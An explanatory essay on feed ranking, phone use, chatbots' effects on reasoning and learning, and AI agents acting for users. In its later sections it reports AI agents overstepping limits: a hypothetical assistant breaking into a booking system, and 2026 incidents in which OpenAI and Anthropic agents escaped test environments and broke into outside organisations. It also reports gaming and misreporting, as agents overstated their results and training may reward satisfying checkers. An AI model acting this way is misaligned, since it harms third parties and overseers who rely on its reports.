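Twitter, now called X, published part of its ranking code in 2023, including the weights it was using. The software multiplied the predicted chance of each action by its weight and added up the results. A like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply had a weight of 13.5. If a user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photograph and a 1% chance of replying to it, the photograph scores 0.185 from these two actions. An irritating political post that the user has a 2% chance of liking and a 3% chance of replying to scores 0.415.

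- Photograph: 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 13.5 = 0.185
- Political post: 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.03 × 13.5 = 0.415

The political post ranks first, although the user is five times as likely to like the photograph. The real formula had more terms, including large penalties for posts that people were likely to report. The weights in the formula serve the same purpose as λ, the weight on discomfort in a building's controller. An office worker can at least feel that the room is hot, but a Twitter user who sees the political post can't tell what it displaced.

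In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared this ranking with a newest-first order by showing people posts from both versions of their own feeds. Users slightly preferred the ranked posts overall, which counts against the idea that ranking only exploits them. But they did not prefer the political posts that the ranking selected, which were more often angry. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved thousands of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to newest-first feeds for three months around the 2020 American election. These users spent much less time on the apps, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. Learned ranking seems to be good at keeping people on the apps, but its other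 effects are harder to establish.

Phone apps were using AI to choose what people saw well before ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022. In 2016, YouTube's engineers described how one neural network narrowed millions of videos down to hundreds and a second ranked them by how long the user was likely to watch. Twitter and Instagram also introduced ranked feeds that year, and Facebook had done so earlier. Engineers can switch off a boiler's learned controller and compare the results, but for phones there is no clean date that separates "before AI" from "after". The claim that phones turned out fine without AI can therefore apply only to a period that ended around ten years ago, if it existed at all.

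### Noticing and responding

Brown and Brooks think phone users fail both conditions for keeping a partner honest, which are detecting exploitation and responding to it. Exploitation is hard to detect because companies don't announce how they keep people scrolling. Responding is hard because people use the same device for banking and government services. They write that "we've lost the battle" by the time someone has picked up the phone for one of these.

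That is too strong. In the survey by Bishop and colleagues, 53% of American adults said they spent too much time on their phones, so many people have noticed a problem, even if they can't say which feature causes it. In the past year, 45% had tried to cut back. Of those, a quarter said they had been very or extremely successful (about 11% of all adults), and another 52% said they had been somewhat successful. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) gave people an app for setting their own daily limits, which reduced their use by about 16%. These results are modest, but a host that reduces a parasite's harm by a sixth is still better off.

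Brown and Brooks's view that users need to act together has better support. Leaving a social network is hard when everyone else stays, whereas a large fish can stop visiting a cleaner wrasse regardless of what other fish do. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) asked American students how much money they would need to give up TikTok for four weeks. The average was about $59. But the students would on average have *paid* about $28 to have most students at their university, themselves included, give it up. Many were using the app because others were on it, though they would have preferred that it not exist.

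Brown and Brooks favour legal limits on addictive features and on the sale of personal data. They cite Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s, which took effect in December 2025, as an example of collective action. A ban addresses the collective trap directly, but it removes any benefits young users were getting.

### Two weeks without mobile internet

If a host does better after biologists remove its bacteria, the bacteria were probably parasites. In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) ran a roughly similar test on phone users. They asked 467 iPhone users to install an app that blocked all internet access on the phone for two weeks. Participants could still call, text and go online on a computer. Half started immediately, while the rest waited two weeks and served as a comparison.

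In the first group, average screen time fell from more than five hours a day to under three. Members' mental health and satisfaction with life improved compared with the waiting group. They also did better on a computer test of sustained attention, by about as much as people typically lose in ten years of ageing. They reported spending more time exercising, being outdoors and seeing other people, which may explain part of the benefit.

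The study's most quoted figure is that 91% of people improved on at least one of the three outcomes, but about 88% would have done so if each outcome had been equally likely to improve or worsen by chance, independently of the others. The comparison between the groups is much better evidence, although everybody knew whether their internet was blocked, and people who expect to feel better often say that they do.

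Only about a quarter of the participants kept the block on for at least ten of the fourteen days. The main analysis included those who gave up, which probably made the measured benefit smaller. The low compliance also shows how hard it is to do without mobile internet, even for people who volunteered to.

The trial supports the parasite argument more than the extended mind argument, but it doesn't distinguish well between them. The block removed maps and online notes along with the feeds, and the researchers did not test whether people missed more appointments or got lost. Even if the phone had been part of their memory, people could have felt better on balance because they also lost the feeds. A trial that blocked only ranked feeds would be a fairer test of Brown and Brooks's claim.

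### A phone on the desk, and facts that people expect to look up

Some researchers have claimed that a phone impairs its owner's thinking even when nobody is using it. In *Brain Drain* (2017), Ward, Duke and colleagues gave hundreds of students tests of memory and reasoning. Those who had left their phones in another room did better than those who had them face down on the desk, although all the phones were silent. Ruiz Pardo and Minda (2022) repeated the experiment and found no such effect. Böttger, Poschik and Zierer (2023) pooled 22 studies in *Does the Brain Drain Effect Really Exist?* and found a small average drop in performance when a phone was present.

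The evidence about looking things up is also disputed. In *Google Effects on Memory*, Sparrow, Liu and Wegner (2011) had people type trivia into a computer. Those who thought the computer would erase the statements remembered more of them than those who thought it would save them. A large replication project in 2018 failed to reproduce another of their experiments, which had suggested that hard questions make people think of computers. The finding about saved statements has held up better, but Schooler and Storm (2021) found this effect only when people had first seen that the saving was reliable.

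That condition makes sense, because people who stop memorising something need to be able to find it later. Psychologists call handing a mental task to something outside the head cognitive offloading, and people have been doing it for a very long time. *Cognitive offloading and its consequences* (Cooperrider, 2026) introduces an interview with the neuroscientist Sam Gilbert by listing fingers, tallies carved in bone, calendars and writing among the earlier tools.

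Gilbert's own experiments show both a benefit and a risk of relying on reminders. Dupont, Zhu and Gilbert (2023) asked people to remember where to drag numbered circles on a screen, with some circles worth more than others. When people could set reminders, they mostly set them for the valuable circles. This also helped them remember the others, apparently because they had less to keep in mind. But when the researchers took the reminders away without warning, people remembered the less valuable circles better than the valuable ones. Someone whose phone dies may similarly remember minor details but not the important information they had saved on it, such as the address of a hospital.

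## Chatbots as partners in thinking

The reminders in Gilbert's experiments contained only what people had put into them. A search engine returns much more, but somebody wrote each page before the search, and other people can read the same page. A large language model writes its answer after the user asks the question.

A chatbot splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It calculates how likely each possible token is to come next, picks one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025) gave ChatGPT the start of a sentence that called the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze inspiring and ended "but his writing is too". ChatGPT continued with "dense and abstract for some readers". A phone keyboard also suggests the next word, but a language model can take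 account of whole documents at once, including the user's own drafts and emails, so it can keep an argument going for pages and fit it to the person who asked.

A chatbot also answers in sentences, the form that much human reasoning takes. A person can therefore repeat the answer or sign their name to it without changing a word, whereas nobody mistakes warm air or a blue line on a map for their own thought.

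### Otto's conditions again

A chatbot can meet three of the four conditions that Clark and Chalmers drew from Otto's notebook. Some people consult one about almost everything, it is as easy to reach as anything else on a phone, and many users trust what it tells them.

It fails the fourth, because Otto had accepted the museum's address before he wrote it down, while nobody can have accepted a paragraph that did not exist until they asked for it. They can accept it when they read it, but people also take up beliefs from books and strangers that way, and we don't usually consider the book or the stranger part of their mind.

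Users often can't check a chatbot's answer. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together usually doesn't know, so they can't tell from the reply alone whether it's right. The same question may also get a different answer the next day, because the software usually picks each word or part of a word partly at random from the likely options.

One exception is chatbots that store facts users have told them. A person who tells such a chatbot their shoe size and asks for it a month later is using the chatbot much as Otto used his notebook.

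### A word in mid-sentence

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo think that the extended mind thesis suits passive tools and that generative AI needs a different description. They begin with a conference speaker who says that Deleuze's writing is "too…" and can't find the word. A colleague offers "abstruse", and the speaker accepts it. The colleague has supplied part of the wording for an opinion the speaker already held.

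Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo call the result of AI acting as a colleague "midtended cognition", from "intended" and "extended". It occurs when a generative system's contributions become part of how a person intentionally produces something, while the person keeps some sense of being its author. A student who pastes in a finished essay and knows that it isn't hers does not meet this definition.

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo describe such cases on two scales. Width is the amount of context the system uses, from the last word typed to everything the person has ever written or read. Depth is how finely the machine's contributions mix with the person's, from whole documents down to sentences, words and letters, and eventually to signals in the body and brain. Most chatbot use is shallow, and they class it as conversation, not midtention. The best current examples of midtention are programmers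 who accept code completions as they type and people who accept suggested phrases in an email.

This makes the first of the five questions, who sets the goal, harder to answer, because the goal may not exist before the machine starts work. A designer may begin a sketch, see how the software continues it, and decide that this is what she wanted. She would say that she had set the goal, which is partly true, but the software helped shape it.

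Some evidence suggests that this happens with opinions. Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked about 1,500 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to favour one side. Its suggestions influenced both what they wrote and the opinions they reported in a survey afterwards.

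The obvious objection is that the colleague at the conference did the same thing. Editors rewrite sentences that authors later defend as their own, and teachers give pupils words for half-formed ideas. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo concede that people often midtend with each other, as jazz musicians do when they improvise. A similar objection applies to older tools. *Editorial for the Topical Collection "Postphenomenology in the Age of AI"* (Mykhailov, 2025) summarises Hamed Yaghoobian's argument that every writing technology contributes to what people write.

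Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo reply that generative AI is not an independent agent with which a person can negotiate, and that a company controls how the AI adapts to its user. They imagine a diner hesitating over the wine list when a voice in his smart glasses recommends a bottle. The wine suits his taste and goes with his fish, but the winemaker has paid for the recommendation. A waiter on commission might recommend the same bottle, but the diner can see the waiter and take his motives into account.

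The objection refutes the claim that midtention is new to human life, but it is much weaker against the claim that midtention is new among machines, because boilers and satellite navigation devices did not generate text to complete their owners' sentences.

### Before the reasoning starts

Psychologists often divide thinking into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. In *The case for human–AI interaction as system 0 thinking*, Chiriatti and colleagues (2024) add an earlier layer, in which AI gathers and arranges the material that the person's intuition and deliberation then work on. They stress that the person still has to supply the meaning. Someone can reason carefully and still go wrong because of what the AI left out. For example, a patient who asks for the three best treatments for back pain may weigh all three and never hear of a fourth.

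But people have always reasoned from material that others prepared. A teacher picks the reading list, and an adviser hands a minister one page with three options on it. Years before ChatGPT, ranked feeds were already selecting what phone users saw. If System 0 includes all of this, it describes something much older than AI. Chatbots differ in that one system can select material for millions of people on nearly any subject, and select differently for each person. Pupils who share a reading list can notice together that something is missing, which is harder when each person gets different material.

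The order implied by "System 0" is also doubtful, since someone who types a question has already begun to think. The name does fit the AI summaries that search engines now display without being asked. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, prefer "System 3", because people may consult AI before, during or instead of their own reasoning. Whether people examine what the AI gives them matters more than the numbering, and researchers can test whether they do.

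### Following wrong answers

Shaw and Nave used questions with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest.

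| Condition | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available, gives the right answer | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available, gives the wrong answer | 31.5% |

People consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half the questions. When it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it about 80% of the time. Their average confidence was 77%, compared with 65% among people working alone.

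Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an answer with little scrutiny instead of delegating a limited task, as they do with a calculator. The 80% figure overstates the effect, because some of those who followed the chatbot would have made the same mistake anyway. Its wrong answer was the one people tend to reach unaided, and those working alone got more than half the questions wrong. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm.

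The table also shows why people might reasonably accept that harm. If the chatbot is right with probability *p*, the expected score with it is 71.0*p* + 31.5(1 − *p*). This equals 45.8, the average score without it, when *p* is about 0.36. On these figures, a chatbot that is right more often than that raises the average score, provided people keep using it in the same way. Good chatbots are right far more often on questions of this kind. Shaw and Nave agree that surrender can be sensible, but they worry that people may not notice when they surrender.

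In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) looked for an effect that sensible delegation would not explain. They asked participants about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's shirts, because a model trained mostly on text was likely to get these wrong. The model they used nearly always gave wrong answers. Participants could always decline to answer.

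In the first of five experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, while people who could consult AI declined 6% of the time. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. In the next experiment, some people earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering was worthwhile only if the answer was more likely to be right than wrong. People with AI still declined only 2% of the time, compared with 21% for people without it. They got 17% right, compared with 33% for people without AI. They rated their confidence at about 74 out of 100, so they must have thought answering was worthwhile.

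Reminding people of the money before every question helped somewhat. In that experiment, people with AI declined to answer 8% of the time when money was at stake and 2% when it wasn't. The last experiment showed people the advice whether or not they wanted it, and the results were much the same. The sharp fall in "I don't know" answers appeared in every design Marcoccia and colleagues tried. The questions were unusual, and three newer models often got most of them right, though all three failed the hardest. Better models will mislead people less often, but people will also get less practice at suspecting errors.

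*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which feedback made a larger difference. Participants discussed five reasoning questions with an adviser and could then change their answers. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, a chatbot that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without feedback, the chatbot that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and the chatbot that was always right was no more persuasive.

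The fourth experiment also bears on the objection that human advisers do the same as AI. People followed chatbots 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. The human advisers were other participants, and people might have followed a doctor or a teacher more often. Still, the comparison suggests that people don't treat a chatbot as just another adviser.

People can often tell when an older machine has failed them, because the room gets cold or the road turns out to be closed. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a job may never find out whether the advice was good.

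### Practising with the answers to hand

Failing to learn is a different harm from accepting one wrong answer. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested for failure to learn in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, a study of nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher explained a maths topic, the pupils practised, and then they took an exam on similar problems without help.

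One group practised with books and notes. Another had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but gave hints instead of answers. The researchers had supplied GPT Tutor with the correct solutions.

| Compared with pupils using books | Practice | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

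In *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, Dolan (2026) reports that most pupils with GPT Base just asked for the answer, and got a correct one only 51% of the time. Both this group and the pupils with GPT Tutor misjudged how well they had done. Those with GPT Base believed they had learned as much as everyone else, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better than the pupils with books.

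The experiment can't fully separate the harm of getting answers from the harm of getting wrong ones, because the two chatbots differed in both respects. The Hechinger Report notes that GPT Base used a wrong method for 42% of the problems. Pupils might have learned more from a more accurate chatbot, or they might have copied from it just as readily. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 analysis of many studies, found no reliable difference between ChatGPT's older and newer models in their effect on learning, which is a hint that accuracy is not the main issue.

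This experiment, like most of those on satellite navigation, measured what people failed to learn rather than what they forgot. For a 15-year-old in a mathematics class, failing to learn may matter more.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) gives better evidence on how people use the tool. In this trial, 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar software library. Those given an AI assistant did not finish significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. But people who asked the assistant to explain things scored much higher than those who had it write the code. The programmers chose how to use it, so the more curious ones might have learned more anyway.

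*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) links generative AI to shorter study times and weaker retention in mathematics, though the effect varied with the students' age and with supervision. It argues that calculators and search engines caused no such decline because they left the reasoning to the student. But Krakauer counts the calculator among the tools that leave people no more capable once the tool is taken away. Both claims may be right, since a calculator does the arithmetic but leaves the student to choose the method, while a chatbot can do both.

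Chatbots can also help people learn. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a 2024 experiment with 274 people, hints and worked solutions written by ChatGPT produced a 17% learning gain, against about 2% with no help. Gains from human tutors' hints did not differ reliably from those with ChatGPT's. In *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, disadvantaged pupils used an AI mentor that gave them questions about their strategies instead of answers, and it appeared to help them manage their own studying.

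How much a chatbot harms learning therefore depends heavily on whether the person still does the exercise. Careful use gives less protection against wrong answers, because the user may have no way to tell which ones are wrong.

### The MIT essays

The most publicised study of chatbots and thinking, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna and colleagues, 2025), is also one of the weaker ones. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the researchers divided 54 people, mostly students, into three groups of 18. One group wrote essays with ChatGPT, one with a search engine and one with neither, while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity.

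The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different parts of the brain is linked. After the first session, 15 of its 18 members could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just handed in, compared with two in each of the other groups. This large gap is unsurprising, since people remember little of what they did not write.

The claim of lasting harm rests on a fourth session, which only 18 people attended. Nine who had previously used ChatGPT wrote without it, and their brain connectivity was lower than that of people who had always written unaided. Kosmyna and colleagues call this "cognitive debt". Vitomir Kovanovic and Rebecca Marrone, education researchers at the University of South Australia, pointed out that the unaided group had already practised writing unaided three times, while the former ChatGPT users were doing it for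 the first time. Stankovic and colleagues (2026) criticised the small sample, the analysis of the brain recordings and inconsistencies in the reporting. Weaker connectivity during an easier task is not damage, and the experiment was too short to detect any.

### Colonoscopies without the green box

Evidence that AI makes people lose an ability they already had comes mainly from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for growths called adenomas, which can turn into cancer. Some hospitals use software that draws a box around suspicious spots on the screen. The software uses image recognition and is not a chatbot, but relying on it could also weaken an expert's own judgement.

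*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) that started the debate. They examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed *without* AI in the three months before and the three months after their clinics introduced it. The doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of the colonoscopies before the introduction and 22.4% after. The study was not randomized, so a change in the patients or the season might explain some of the fall.

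*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through about 5,000 procedures. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study measured the share of procedures in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
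| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After its removal, neither group differed reliably from its starting level. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI for other patients at the time, and that the effect fades once the AI is gone. If so, the decline resembles a habit of waiting for the AI's box more than a loss of skill.

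The Norwegian trial is reassuring but small. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, and the results for the experienced group are uncertain enough that a moderate decline is still possible. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a study of six doctors, even found that those who trained with AI performed better afterwards. Nobody has yet followed doctors who have worked with AI for ten years.

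### New moves in Go

The best evidence that AI can make people more inventive comes from professional players of the board game Go. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, in March 2016. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021, using a later program to rate each move.

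The quality of human Go play had changed little for decades, then rose clearly after AlphaGo. Players also made more moves that nobody had made in the same position before, and these new moves were more often good.

Some of the moves that were new to the human record may have been copied from AI programs. Using an AI program as the judge also favours players who have studied such programs. But professionals have to play tournaments without assistance, so they had at least learned something they could use alone. They also had advantages over the pupils in Turkey, because they were already experts, they studied with the program and then competed without it, and they found out after every game whether they had won.

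### When access stops

In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used the ban to study programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub. In their first analysis, Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while more Italians turned to tools to bypass the block.

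Their later analysis of more than 36,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries had a less dramatic result. Experienced programmers became less productive at routine tasks, but less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code. ChatGPT was four months old at the time, and few people had arranged their work around it.

Cheng, Lin and Zhao found in *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* that share trading fell during ChatGPT outages, especially in companies that had just released news. Some investors apparently preferred to wait rather than trade without it.

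On 10 June 2025, ChatGPT was slow or unavailable to many people for more than ten hours after a routine update cut some of OpenAI's servers off from the network. People could switch to a competitor such as Claude or Gemini, or do the work themselves, so the failure was milder than a blackout in Phoenix. Such an outage would be worse for someone who had never learned to do the work, and worse still if the competing services failed at the same time.

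People can also lose a chatbot while the service is running. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. GPT-5 scored higher on most tests, but many users protested, and some said they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days, then withdrew it from ChatGPT again in February 2026. These users were in what Ihde called an alterity relation, dealing with the machine as if it were another party, and they did not accept a more capable model as a substitute for the one they knew.

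## AI agents that act on a person's behalf

A chatbot can suggest a restaurant, but an AI agent can also place the order for the user. Developers build agents by letting a language model operate software, such as a web browser or the apps on a phone, or work with a programmer's files. The person states a goal, and the agent works out the steps and carries them out.

In February 2026 Google announced that its Gemini assistant would operate apps for users on some Pixel and Samsung phones, starting with a few apps for ordering food and hailing rides. The assistant works in a separate window, where the user can watch it tap and type, and the user gives the final confirmation.

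### Dinner for four

Suppose someone asks this kind of assistant to get dinner for four from the Thai place near the station, for seven o'clock and under $80, and adds that Sam can't have peanuts.

1. The model interprets the goal. There may be two Thai restaurants near the station, and the $80 may or may not include the tip. Sam might dislike peanuts or have a dangerous allergy.
2. It makes a plan: open the delivery app, find the restaurant, choose dishes, set the time and stop before paying.
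3. The phone sends the model a picture of the screen or a list of its buttons. The model picks one action, such as tapping the search box, and the phone carries it out.
4. The model gets the new screen and checks it against the plan. If the restaurant can't deliver before a quarter to eight, the agent has to accept a late dinner, try somewhere else or ask the user.
5. After perhaps twenty rounds of acting and checking, the user sees the order and approves it.

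The agent repeatedly acts and checks the result, much as a thermostat does. A thermostat can subtract the room's temperature from its target, but the model can't use subtraction to compare a bag of noodles with what four people wanted to eat, so it has to judge the difference itself. If it mistakenly treated the peanuts as a matter of taste at the start, it will probably repeat that mistake when it checks the order at the end.

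The agent also has many more ways to reach its target. Even the learned controller that DeepMind and Google tried with Trane only chose settings for one chiller plant, within limits people had written down. An agent can use any app or website its software can open, and nobody lists its options beforehand.

Mistakes can build up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time has about a 67% chance of completing twenty steps without an error, or about 82% if checking catches half of the errors. But agents have become much better at long tasks. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, cites a test by METR, a group that evaluates AI. METR put the limit for one Claude model at tasks of 16 hours or more, close to the longest it could measure.

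A thermostat controls only a boiler, but an agent that orders a meal has to work with a restaurant, a delivery company and the owner of an app. App owners earn money from advertisements and suggestions that an agent may skip. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over an agent that shopped on Amazon for its users, alleging that Perplexity disguised the agent as an ordinary browser. The next month ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, released a phone assistant in China that could operate other companies' apps. Some users soon had trouble logging in to WeChat, and ByteDance stopped the assistant from operating that app.

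### The principal-agent problem

Economists have long studied what happens when one person, the principal, has another, the agent, act for them. The principal-agent problem is the difficulty of getting the agent to act in the principal's interest when the principal can't watch everything the agent does. It arises when the two have different interests and the agent knows more about the work.

Estate agents are a well-documented example of agents whose interests can differ from their clients'. One who keeps 1.5% of the sale price gains only $150 by holding out for an extra $10,000, so she may prefer a quick sale to a higher price. In *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed* (2008), Steven Levitt and Chad Syverson compared nearly 100,000 home sales around Chicago. Estate agents' own homes sold for about 3.7% more than comparable homes they sold for clients, and stayed on the market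 about 9.5 days longer.

The company that runs an AI agent might take a commission, as in the example of the smart glasses and the wine. The agent can also go wrong when nobody stands to gain. Google DeepMind calls this misalignment, which The Decoder explains as pursuing a goal in ways that deviate from human intent. In DeepMind's example, somebody asks an AI assistant to buy cinema tickets, and it breaks into the booking system to get seats other people have already taken. A human assistant would know without being told not to do this.

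People also cannot always rely on an agent's own report of its work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI, in which agents tried to invent a training method as good as one in a recent human paper that the models had not seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain. The agents' write-ups overstated their results, so a manager who read only those would have thought the work much better than it was.

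With human delegates, penalties make up for much of what the principal can't see. Suppose a cleaner saves $20 by skipping a room and would lose a contract worth $200 if the client found out. If the client checks more than one visit in ten, skipping the room loses the cleaner more on average than it saves. The same is true of any cheating when the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds the gain. The checks also discourage skipping on the visits the client doesn't check, because the cleaner can't tell which ones those will be.

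The penalties that deter people from doing bad work don't carry over well to AI agents. An AI agent has no money to sue for, no livelihood to lose and no neighbours to be ashamed in front of. If a user checks one in ten of its orders, she will catch about a tenth of the bad ones, but the threat of a check may not improve the orders she doesn't check. Developers can use the errors they find to train the model, which is a sort of substitute for punishment, but training may also teach it to produce work that satisfies the checker without being right.

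The company behind an agent has money and a reputation. When Air Canada's chatbot gave Jake Moffatt wrong information about a discount for bereaved travellers, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered Air Canada to pay him about C$812. The case was fairly easy because the chatbot was on the airline's own website. If a customer's assistant orders the wrong dinner through somebody else's app, the customer, the assistant's maker and the app's owner can each blame the others.

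AI agents have some advantages over human agents for the people they act for. A company can record everything an AI agent does, which few estate agents would accept, and can test it on the same task a thousand times before trusting it with a real one. But someone still has to read the records, and the tests went wrong in the summer of 2026.

### Agents outside the test environment

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent had left its test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the agent ran on two OpenAI models and was trying to cheat on an internal evaluation. Anthropic also disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

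Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the OpenAI models had crossed a boundary but had not set their own goals. People had given them the task, and OpenAI was able to shut them down. This is a fair correction to the more excited commentary, but it isn't very reassuring about delegation. In the cinema example, too, a person sets the goal, and the trouble comes from how the agent pursues it. An agent doesn't need goals of its own to harm those who had no part in the task, such as Hugging Face.

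The European Union's AI Act requires companies that build the most powerful models to work out how those models could cause harm and to make that harm less likely. The EU's AI Office has had the power to enforce this since 2 August 2026. Both companies gave it documents voluntarily. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said on 14 October that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models.

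By early December the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that these could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

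It isn't clear that the AI Act applies, because it exempts research and both agents got out during tests. Some lawyers think the Act therefore doesn't cover the incidents, but Bloomberg's sources said they could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The answer matters for the principal-agent problem. If penalties can't deter the software, they have to deter the developer, and an exemption for testing would remove those penalties at the stage when both incidents happened.

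### How much work the laboratories have handed over

AI companies use agents heavily in their own research, and some have published figures on this. Chan, Padarath and colleagues had called for such figures in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), because tests of what models can do may not show how much real work those models have taken over.

Anthropic estimates that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Its post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, also covers agent oversight and computing power use. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records for July and sorted them into 542 categories, some nested inside others. Claude examined how staff carried out the tasks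 and how much AI they used. A separate Claude grader then rated each on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

At the "led" level, just below full autonomy, the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous, but AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it.

By contrast, Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in its October 2026 safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon*, and said that people remain involved although AI is taking over some of the work. Yet Google has also said that AI generates 75% of its new code, which human developers review, according to The Decoder's *75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. The share was 25% in October 2024.

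These statements can be reconciled because they describe different things. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to speed up a slow program. The agent writes all 200 lines, she tells it once to try another approach, and she approves the result. Google would count all of the new code as written by AI. A person also remained involved, which fits the description in Google's safety report. A grader using Anthropic's scale might well say that the AI led the task.

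Anthropic's figure also covers tasks other than coding, and it relies on Claude's ratings of its own work. Outsiders can't easily check it. METR got unusual access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help competitors. METR added that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

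Agents can do a large share of the work without a large gain in speed. If they did 26% of the work in no time and everything else took as long as before, the whole would take 74% of the time, making it about 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed this way, agents would have to do half the work. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports a roughly consistent assessment from Anthropic, which wrote in August that it considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. The calculation is crude, since the 26% doesn't measure hours and AI also speeds up work that people lead.

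OpenAI's figures suggest that work is being handed over to agents unevenly. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents complete, without human help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They do well at checking on the progress of a training run but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models. OpenAI says that people are still central to the work, but some of its researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agents' computing in a day, which suggests that they depend on the agents.

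### Approvals and exceptions

Licklider distinguished machines that extend a person from systems that leave people only the jobs the machines don't do. An AI assistant that orders someone's dinner still seems to extend her, since she said what she wanted and will know that evening whether she got it. It is less clear that an agent extends a programmer who has to approve its file changes every minute or two.

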